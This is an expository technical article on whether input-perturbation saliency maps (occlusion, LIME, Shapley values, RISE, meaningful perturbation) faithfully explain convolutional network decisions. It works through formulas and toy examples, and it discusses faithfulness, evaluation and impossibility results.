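# Whether input-perturbation saliency maps faithfully explain convolutional network decisions, and how to compare them

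## Saliency maps, masking and the meaning of faithfulness

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its importance to one output of a neural network. Laid over a photograph as a heat map, it shows which parts of the picture mattered when a classifier labelled it "ladybug" or "malignant". One way to make such a map is input perturbation, which involves hiding part of the image, running the network again, and recording how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this idea to convolutional networks, then the leading type of image classifier, by covering portions of a scene to find which of them mattered for the classification. Researchers have since used the same operation to grade saliency maps of every kind, including those made without perturbation. Any doubt about how hiding pixels affects the network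 therefore applies to both perturbation maps and the tests used to grade saliency maps.

### The classifier and its score

A convolutional network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies a linear operation to its input, mostly by sliding small grids of learned weights across it, and then a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The last layer outputs one number per class. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used throughout this literature, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in all) and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class in the standard version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

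Those raw numbers are called logits, and they can take any value. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

When pixels are masked, a saliency map can differ depending on whether it measures logits or probabilities. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and both classes have a logit of 4 while all others are negligible. Each then has a probability of 0.5. If covering the cat lowers its logit to 1 and leaves the dog's at 4, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.95, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. A map built on probabilities would mark the cat as counting against "dog", while a map built on logits would give it zero. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason, since a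 class probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Many perturbation methods still record the probability, so it helps to check which measure a given result uses.

Each saliency map is also specific to one class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran the same procedure twice on a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, changing only the target class. The procedure picked out the white scoop at the bottom of the glass for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle over the top for "chocolate sauce".

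### Gradients and perturbations

An attribution method is any procedure that produces a saliency map. Four well-known ones work from the inside of the network:

- The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues gives each pixel the size of the derivative of the class logit with respect to that pixel, which is to say how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change there.
- Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image, and scales them so that the pixel values add up to the difference between the two outputs.
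- Grad-CAM, the work of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which leaves a coarse map of perhaps 14 × 14 cells.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same until it reaches the pixels.

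All of these methods need gradients, activations or weights. A perturbation method needs only a way to submit images and read the outputs. In its simplest form, the importance of a patch is the score of the original image minus the score with that patch hidden. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that this works even on a network that someone else runs behind an online service. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), writing from Volkswagen, give the example of a carmaker that has to validate a supplier's model without seeing its weights, in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*.

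Masking can also reveal dependence that a gradient misses. A gradient describes only how the output changes right next to the input, where the network's response can be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the variable no importance, even though the output depends entirely on it. Setting x to 0 reveals the dependence because the output drops from 1 to 0.

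Hiding patches is slow because each hidden patch requires another run of the network. In the timings of Samek and colleagues on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, layer-wise relevance propagation produced about 204 maps per second, integrated gradients 5.8, and patch-by-patch hiding 2.4, even with fairly large patches of 32 × 32 pixels. These timings come from older hardware, but finer patches still require more runs.

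### The masking formula

A standard network has no input that means "nothing here". Every pixel must have some value, so hiding a pixel always means replacing it. Nearly all perturbation methods for images do this with one formula:

masked image = M × X + (1 − M) × A

X is the original image, and A, the baseline image, supplies the replacement pixels. M, the mask, is an array of values from 0 to 1 that set how much of each original pixel to keep. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, with the same mask value for all three colour channels. An original pixel is unchanged where M is 1 and fully replaced by the baseline pixel where M is 0. Values in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 200 in X and 40 in A, and M is 0.25 there, the result is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 40 = 80.

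Methods differ mainly in how they choose the mask M. To hide one patch, the mask is all ones except for a square of zeros. RISE, a widely used method, averages the results of thousands of random masks, while other methods search for a single mask that has a large effect. The choice of A also matters, because black, grey or blurred filling can each introduce evidence of its own. The formula measures how the output differs between the real pixels and one particular substitute, and "with this region removed" is shorthand for that substitution.

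### Faithful and plausible maps

The field's stock example is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) with a deliberately bad classifier. The classifier was a linear model on top of features from a pre-trained convolutional network, trained on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies that were hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

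Suppose this classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf", and one saliency map highlights the snow while another highlights the dog's face, ears and muzzle. The second map is more plausible, because a person would use those features to tell the two animals apart. But only the snow map is faithful, because the classifier based its decision on the snow.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They wrote about language processing, but the definitions apply to images with little change. A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads a convincing account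 of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

The husky experiment also measured how a faithful explanation affects readers. Twenty-seven graduate students with some training in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and the same students answered both times with no comparison group, so seeing the pictures again may explain part of the change. More importantly, the experimenters knew that the classifier relied on snow only because they had planted that cue. If the explanations had wrongly highlighted the dog, the students' reactions would not have revealed the error.

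Medical imaging shows the same gap without any planted cue. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Most of the class-specific maps picked out the lesion in malignant cases, but when the researchers hid each map's highest-ranked regions, the classifier's confidence fell much faster for some maps than for others. The model was a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, and its accuracy was only 0.57 over three classes, so the ranking of methods may not transfer. Even so, Poolpol and colleagues argue that faithfulness concerns the model as it is, so a faithful map of a poor classifier should show the poor reasons for its decisions.

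### Necessary regions and sufficient regions

The claim that a region drives the output can mean that the region is necessary, so removing it lowers the score, or that it is sufficient, so keeping it and hiding everything else preserves the score. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) used both meanings as search targets, looking for the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region was a small piece of one animal, with part of a face and some whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the network labelled it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it also had to cover the evidence from the other seals.

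Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, give the example of a picture of two dogs. Either dog is enough for the label "dog", so a map that covers one of them passes the sufficiency test. But if that dog is removed, the other still supports the label.

The smallest case has two regions, left and right, and two imaginary classifiers. One classifier needs both regions, as when a label depends on two parts appearing together, and the other needs only one, as with the two dogs.

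| Regions left visible | Score if both are needed | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left only | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column both regions are required, whereas in the last column either one is enough. Hiding one region at a time gives both regions full importance for the first classifier and none for the second, so the second classifier's map of the two-dog picture is blank. A method that divides the total change of 1 between the regions and treats them alike gives each region one half in both cases, so the two maps are identical even though the classifiers combine the regions differently. A map with one number per region cannot record how regions combine, so Jacovi and Goldberg list the independent contribution of each part of an input among the hidden assumptions of heat maps.

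In real networks, a region that is sufficient on its own can stop being sufficient when a few more pixels are restored. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, defined both properties in terms of masks and computed approximate pixel sets for several networks. ResNet-50 labelled one of their photographs "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels was enough to reproduce the label. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt", though it was "ladybug" again when the whole image was visible.

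It also matters whether "sufficient" means enough to preserve the label or enough to preserve the confidence. Across three networks, the sets sufficient for the label that Kelly and Chockler found with their own tool, ReX, averaged about 4% of the image. For a picture of a washbasin, such a set kept the label, but confidence fell from 0.6 for the full photograph to 0.04. Sets that were both sufficient and necessary, and that also matched the original confidence, averaged about 53% of the image. All these figures come from a single masking value, so they describe sufficiency only against that background.

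### Why there is no answer key

Engineers can test a classifier against human labels, but nobody can supply correct explanations to test saliency maps against. An expert would have to understand how a trained network decides before writing down its correct saliency map, as Samek and colleagues point out, and would then not need the map. Human ratings of maps are no substitute, because they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

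Scoring a saliency map by how much of it falls inside a box around the animal can penalize a faithful map. The snow map of the husky would score poorly. Maps for good classifiers can also lose points, since surroundings are sometimes real evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

The remaining option is to test a map on the network itself, by hiding the pixels it ranks highest and seeing whether the score falls. The most common measures, deletion and insertion scores, use this idea. But a sharp fall may mean either that the map found the pixels that matter or that the masked image is so unlike the training data that the network's output has become unreliable. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished the effects of altering the image from faults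 in the network or the attribution method. They turned to axioms, properties that any good method should have on mathematical grounds.

Axioms narrow the choice of attribution methods but do not determine a single correct map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show why using the product of two inputs that both equal 1. Integrated gradients gives each input half of the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second input when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline. Even complete knowledge of a function therefore does not determine a unique map without a choice of baseline.

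The same problem arises with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem for them, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and every measure is a proxy. A verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is probably unrealistic in any case. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, since every explanation simplifies, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

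Two questions remain about perturbation maps of convolutional networks. The first is whether the maps reflect what the network's output depends on when the input is the intact image. The second is what would justify calling one map better when two maps of the same decision disagree.

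## Maps made by hiding patches, superpixels and random regions

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods into one scheme, in which every perturbation method requires three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to record, and how to condense the responses into one number per region. Two methods that run a network on the same masked images and record the same scores can still produce different maps if they differ in the last choice.

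### A sliding square

The simplest method moves a square across the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map in which low values mark the places that matter.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car with writing on it, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A map of that feature alone would therefore have highlighted the wrong region.

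The method runs the network once per position, plus once for the intact image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared it with their own method, *RISE*, using a 64 × 64 square moved 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside a 224 × 224 image, it has 21 × 21 = 441 positions.

A grey square is itself a visible object, and prediction-difference analysis tries to avoid adding one. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced each 10 × 10 patch with content that its surroundings make likely. They took the 14 × 14 patch around it, used the outer pixels to predict the inner ones with a multivariate normal distribution, and drew ten samples. The average class probability over the ten filled-in images stands for the prediction without the patch. The patch then receives a "weight of evidence":

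weight of evidence = log2(odds with the original patch) − log2(odds without it), where odds = probability / (1 − probability)

A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 gives log2(9) − log2(1), or about 3.2. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 gives about 3.5, so the smaller drop counts for slightly more on this scale. Negative values mark patches whose removal raises the probability. The window moves one pixel at a time, and each pixel's value is the average over all the windows that contained it.

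This takes a lot of computation. A 224 × 224 image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 window positions, and ten samples at each position require about 462,000 network calls. On 2017 hardware, one image took 70 minutes with VGG-16 and 20 minutes with the older AlexNet.

Filling a patch from its surroundings also changes what the map measures. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a pixel then scores highly only if the class depends on it and its neighbours do not predict it. When they filled patches of a saxophone photograph from other images, without regard to the surroundings, the map marked many pixels as important that their neighbours could predict. When they filled from the surroundings, the map no longer marked those pixels and was tighter. But a pixel can now score low because the filling restored the evidence, even if the network relies heavily on that evidence.

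### LIME on superpixels

Square patches cut across the edges of objects. *Why Should I Trust You?*, which also reported the husky experiment, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which instead divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar colour. LIME hides many superpixels at once, in random combinations, and uses a regression to estimate how much each one contributed to the network's output.

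Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure of the image version:

1. An algorithm called quickshift splits the image into superpixels, often between 50 and 100 of them.
2. For each new image, a coin toss decides whether each superpixel stays or gives way to its own mean colour.
3. The network returns the class probability for each of 1,000 such images.
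4. A linear model is fitted to the results, with z = 1 for a visible superpixel and z = 0 for a hidden one.

The linear model has the form

score ≈ b0 + b1 z1 + b2 z2 + … + bd zd

and the coefficient b of each superpixel is its importance. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the regression weights, which favour masked images close to the original. By default, the intact image has weight 1 and an image with half its superpixels hidden has weight of about 0.5. However, each of the 70 or so superpixels is hidden or kept at random with equal probability, so nearly every sample has about half of them hidden. The fit therefore describes how the network behaves on half-hidden images, which differ considerably from the intact photograph.

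The segmentation limits what a LIME map can show. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies the segmentation separately for classifiers of scanned pages, where patches of similar colour may not match meaningful units. A LIME map also cannot show evidence that has no location. The original LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain.

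Mean-colour filling can also hide very little from the classifier. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and masked every segment but one. Filling the masked segments with mean colours left the probability at 77%, while filling them with black reduced it to 9%. When hiding almost the whole picture changes the score by only six percentage points, the regression has very little change to attribute to individual superpixels.

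### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, replace that judgement with a rule for sharing out a total. Write v(S) for the network's score when the superpixels in the set S are visible and filling covers the rest. Now start with everything hidden and reveal the superpixels one by one in a random order. Each one changes the score by some amount when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

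value of j = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of superpixels and |S| is the number in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the superpixels in which exactly the members of S come before j. The values always add up to v(everything visible) − v(everything hidden).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its usual name, SHAP, and supported it with a proof. They showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The proof takes v as given. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling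 Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, stress that each way of filling hidden regions defines a different v, so one network and one image have many sets of Shapley values. They also point out that hiding a single region in an otherwise intact image measures just one term of the Shapley sum, with weight 1/n, or 2% with 50 superpixels.

Exact values need the score of every combination of visible superpixels. With 50 superpixels that is 2^50, or about 10^15 network calls, so in practice everyone samples. Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, uses the same on/off inputs and the same kind of regression as LIME, and changes only the weights. An image with s of n superpixels visible gets the weight

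(n − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s from n) × s × (n − s) ]

For n = 50 superpixels, the images with a single visible superpixel have about 13 times the total weight of those with 25. Kernel SHAP thus relies most on images that are almost completely hidden or almost completely visible, which LIME rarely produces because it keeps or hides each superpixel with equal probability. The user chooses the number of calls to the network, and fewer calls mean more sampling error.

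### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the score the network gives on average when that pixel is visible and chance decides about the rest. With X for the image, M for a random mask of zeros and ones, f for the class probability and black as the filling,

S(pixel) = expected value of f(M × X), given that M(pixel) = 1

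If masks that keep a certain pixel tend to score highly, that pixel probably matters. To compute this, write the expectation as a sum over every possible mask m:

S(pixel) = sum over m of f(m × X) × P(M = m, given M(pixel) = 1)

A mask that hides the pixel has conditional probability zero. One that shows it has its ordinary probability, divided by the probability p that the pixel is visible. Both cases fit into the single expression m(pixel) × P(M = m) / p, which gives

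S(pixel) = (1/p) × sum over m of f(m × X) × m(pixel) × P(M = m)

There are far too many masks to add up, so RISE draws N of them at random and takes the average:

S(pixel) ≈ 1/(pN) × sum over the N sampled masks of f(M × X) × M(pixel)

The whole map is therefore a sum of the masks, each multiplied by the score it produced.

Choosing every pixel independently would work badly. A 224 × 224 image would have 2^50,176 possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that such fine speckle can disturb a network in the way adversarial noise does. They build coarse, smooth masks with these settings:

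1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros, each cell being 1 with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 area, shifted by a random number of pixels up to 32 in each direction.

They used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG-16, running the network once per mask. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, and the formula weights each score by how visible the pixel is, so each value in the finished map is only approximately the average score when that pixel is visible.

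One example shows why such maps are attractive. ResNet-50 identified both sheep and a cow in a photograph of a flock, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data. The map does not test that suggestion, but it gives an engineer something specific to check.

### Two goldfish

A small example shows how the summaries differ. An image has three patches. A and B each contain a goldfish, and C is irrelevant. Masks keep each patch with probability 0.5. One hypothetical network gives "goldfish" a score of 1 if at least one fish is visible, as in the two-dog picture of the previous section, and another does so only if both are visible. Otherwise, the score is 0.

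| Method | Either fish suffices (A, B, C) | Network needs both fish (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| RISE minus the mean score | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| LIME with equal weights and no penalty | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The first row follows the same pattern as the two-dog picture. For the network that needs only one of the two fish, RISE gives A a value of 1 because every mask that shows A scores 1. A mask that shows C scores 1 unless it hides both fish, which happens a quarter of the time, so C gets 0.75. For the Shapley values, whichever fish appears first raises the score from 0 to 1. Each fish comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

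When the network needs both fish, a mask that shows A scores 1 only if it also shows B, so masks showing A average 0.5. A mask that shows C scores 1 only if it also shows both fish, so masks showing C average 0.25. The Shapley calculation gives the credit to whichever fish appears second, which is again each fish half the time.

Hiding one patch at a time is the only method in the table that clearly separates the two networks, but a user who saw only the blank map could not tell whether the picture had two redundant fish or nothing that mattered. Prediction-difference analysis has the same problem because it also removes one patch at a time. A larger sliding square helps only if it covers both fish.

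LIME and Shapley values highlight the fish in both cases and cannot distinguish between the two. RISE's values differ between the columns only in overall level, since the gap between fish and background is 0.25 in both. Most software stretches a heat map so that its lowest value gets the coldest colour and its highest the warmest, which makes the two RISE maps identical.

The original LIME paper suggests reporting how well the linear model fits. In both cases the best linear fit is off by exactly 0.25 on every masked image. A reader can tell from an error that large that the patches interact, but not whether either patch is enough on its own or both are needed.

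Hiding patches in pairs does reveal it. Hiding both fish lowers the score by 1 in either network. This is more than the sum of the separate drops (0 + 0) if either fish suffices, and less than that sum (1 + 1) if the network needs both. Testing every pair takes a moderate amount of computation, since 50 superpixels form 1,225 pairs, but the amount grows quickly for larger groups.

LIME and Shapley values agree here only because there are two fish. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that fires only if every part of a shape is bright, and found that when the shape spans p superpixels, LIME gives each of them a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). Shapley values give each superpixel 1/p. With five superpixels, each gets about 0.06 from LIME and 0.2 from Shapley values. A finer segmentation can therefore shrink LIME's coefficients until sampling noise hides them, even though the network has not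 changed.

### Noise in RISE maps

In the table, RISE gives the irrelevant patch C a value of 0.75. Raw RISE values cannot be negative, as *REVEX* (2024), which adapts six removal methods to video, also notes. Regions that do not matter get the mean score. This offset would be harmless if it were exactly the same everywhere, but with a finite number of masks it varies across the image.

Consider an image on which the score stays near some value c whatever the mask hides. The correct map is flat. The RISE estimate for a pixel is then

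c × (number of masks that showed the pixel) / (pN)

By chance, some pixels appear in a few more masks than others. The count has a standard deviation of sqrt(N p (1 − p)), so the noise in the map is

c × sqrt((1 − p) / (pN))

For c = 0.9, p = 0.5 and N = 8,000, this comes to 0.01. That is small next to 0.9, but the map contains no signal here, so a heat map stretched to the full colour range would show only noise. Bilinear enlargement lowers the figure by about a third. It also gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same error, so the noise forms smooth blobs about the size of a grid cell, which are easy to mistake for evidence. Halving the noise takes four times as many masks.

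Real images lie somewhere between this case and a strong signal. Petsiuk and colleagues show several maps in which the object stands out but blotches remain in the background, which they attribute partly to sampling. The problem should be worst when the prediction stays confident under most masks, as with an object that fills the frame, because c is then high and no single region changes the score much. A later section covers measurements of how quickly the maps settle as masks are added.

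A simple correction removes most of the noise. Subtract the mean score over all masks from each score before weighting the masks:

corrected S(pixel) = 1/(pN) × sum over the sampled masks of [ f(M × X) − mean score ] × M(pixel)

If the score never changes, every bracket is zero and the map is flat. If the score varies a little, the noise depends on the size of that variation and no longer on the score's level. Suppose the scores scatter around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for reasons unrelated to a given pixel. For masks of zeros and ones, the noise at that pixel falls from about 0.01 to 0.05 / sqrt(pN), or 0.0008. On average, the correction subtracts the same amount from every pixel, so it doesn't change how a noise-free map would rank them. It also moves irrelevant regions to zero and lets regions that count against the class go negative.

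The corrected map turns out to be closely related to LIME. When LIME weights all its samples equally and has plenty of them, Garreau and Mardaoui show, the coefficient of a superpixel is

2 × (mean score with the superpixel visible − overall mean score)

which is twice the corrected RISE value, as the table confirms. Much of the apparent difference between the two methods therefore comes from the shape of the hidden regions, the filling and LIME's weights.

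### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The goldfish example shows that networks that behave differently can have the same attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

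The theorem concerns a particular question, namely how the output responds when a feature moves a little way from its present value. A user might want to know whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, or whether the network ignores the pixel. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood at least some of the time. A black baseline satisfies this for any pixel that is not nearly black.
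- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under the two assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour does no better in the worst case than tossing a coin. Its specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent, each measured for the least favourable model.

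A one-pixel example shows the idea of the proof. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Two networks both output 0.7 at brightness 0.8 and 0.2 at brightness 0, so completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be 0.5 in both. But the attribution can be the same even if brightening the pixel slightly from 0.8 would raise the first network's output and lower the second's.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so a real trained network might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the network's response. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients and LIME, to which the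 theorem does not apply. The experiment provides little evidence about region-level maps of larger networks, because single pixels are a hard test and this version of LIME added random noise to pixel values instead of switching superpixels off.

Among the perturbation methods described here, the theorem covers only Shapley values, in the common version that fills hidden features independently of the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result when the filling depends on the visible features, but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover the other methods because they are not complete. In the goldfish example the attributions should add up to 1, but hiding one patch at a time gives totals of 0 and 2, and RISE gives 2.75 and 1.25. LIME's coefficients for the five-piece shape add up to 5/16. The theorem concerns how little attributions reveal when a method satisfies completeness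 and linearity, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore too broad.

Falling outside the theorem, however, is little reason to trust a method. A method with binary masks gives the network each pixel only at its original value or at the fill value. Two networks with the same outputs on all those masked images therefore get identical maps, even if they respond very differently to a slight change in brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among several perturbation methods that often work better in practice than Shapley values, but for which nobody had established mathematically when they can be trusted.

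They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the network about it directly. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a network's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% probability and never raise a false alarm, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. Finding out what happens when a particular filling replaces a particular region is simpler and takes only one extra network call.

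*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features. It presents its own impossibility result, which needs only very simple functions and one group of correlated features, and then shows that group attributions can succeed where single-feature attributions fail. In the goldfish picture, A and B would share one score. The right groups are hard to find, however, because an image with 50 superpixels has about 10^15 possible groups.

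## Maps made by searching for a small decisive region

Gradient descent can find a decisive region without trying every group of superpixels. The gradient of the class score with respect to the mask shows where hiding a little more would change the score most, and a few hundred small steps lead to one region. Because the search needs gradients, it does not work on a network available only through an online service.

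### Deleting evidence or preserving it

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score. Their search, known as meaningful perturbation, minimises the sum

λ1 × sum of (1 − M) + λ2 × roughness of M + class score of the masked image

M is the mask, as before. The three terms work as follows:

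- The sum of (1 − M) is the amount of image hidden. Without this term, the search could simply hide everything.
- Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the third power. A jump from 0 to 1 in one step costs 1, while the same change over ten equal steps costs 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01, so the search prefers soft edges.
- The class score, here the softmax probability, is what the search tries to lower.

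The opposite version preserves evidence by searching for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when the filling covers everything else. It minimises λ1 × (sum of M) − class score.

Running both the deleting and the preserving search can distinguish the two goldfish networks of the previous section, which LIME and Shapley values could not do. If either fish is enough for the network, the deleting search has to hide both and the preserving search keeps only one. If the network needs both fish, the deleting search hides only one and the preserving search keeps both. But when a search selects only one fish, the choice is arbitrary, and the map doesn't show that the other would have worked as well.

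The result is easy to check by hand. On GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, the mask for "chocolate sauce" hid a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then hid each object separately and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at.

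### Masks that fool the network

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial patterns, tiny changes to an image that people hardly notice but that completely change the output. A finely detailed mask can create such a pattern while hiding almost nothing. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, an unconstrained search left a pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky around it. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely alters a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

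A rough calculation shows why the size penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose M drops from 1 to 0.98 at half of the 50,176 pixels, so that the mask hides only 1% of the image in total. Suppose this change at any one pixel moves the score by the same tiny amount c, up or down at random. If the half is chosen at random, most of the effects cancel and the score moves by about 158c. But the search can choose the roughly 25,000 pixels where the change lowers the score, for a total drop of about 25,000c.

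Fong and Vedaldi used several safeguards. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells and enlarged it eightfold, so each cell covers 64 pixels whose effects largely cancel. Under the assumptions above, the best choice of cells achieves about 2,500c, a tenth of what single pixels allow. They also blurred the enlarged mask, shifted it randomly against the image by up to three pixels, and used the average score, so a pattern that works only in exact alignment gains little. The roughness penalty discourages any remaining fine detail. Filling with blur also helps, because filling with a constant colour or noise makes sharp contrasts easier to produce.

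The finished masks were smoothed further, cut into plain shapes with hard edges, and tested on 5,000 images with three fillings: blur, a constant colour and noise. The score fell quickly with all three. A fooling pattern tuned to one filling would probably stop working after those changes, so this is good evidence that the masks covered regions that matter when hidden. It does not show that these were the smallest such regions.

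### Fixing the area

The weights λ1 and λ2 have no natural values, yet they affect which mask is chosen. Suppose one mask hides 10% of the image and leaves a class score of 0.2, while another hides 40% and leaves 0.1. If the penalty for hiding the whole image is 0.5, the sums of score and penalty are 0.25 and 0.30, and the smaller mask is chosen because its sum is lower. If the penalty is 0.2, the sums are 0.22 and 0.18, and the larger mask is chosen.

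Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this choice by fixing the area the mask keeps. Their main version preserves evidence by finding, among sufficiently smooth masks that keep, say, 10% of the image, the one with the highest class score. They repeated the search for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks whose score reaches a chosen level, by default the score of the intact image.

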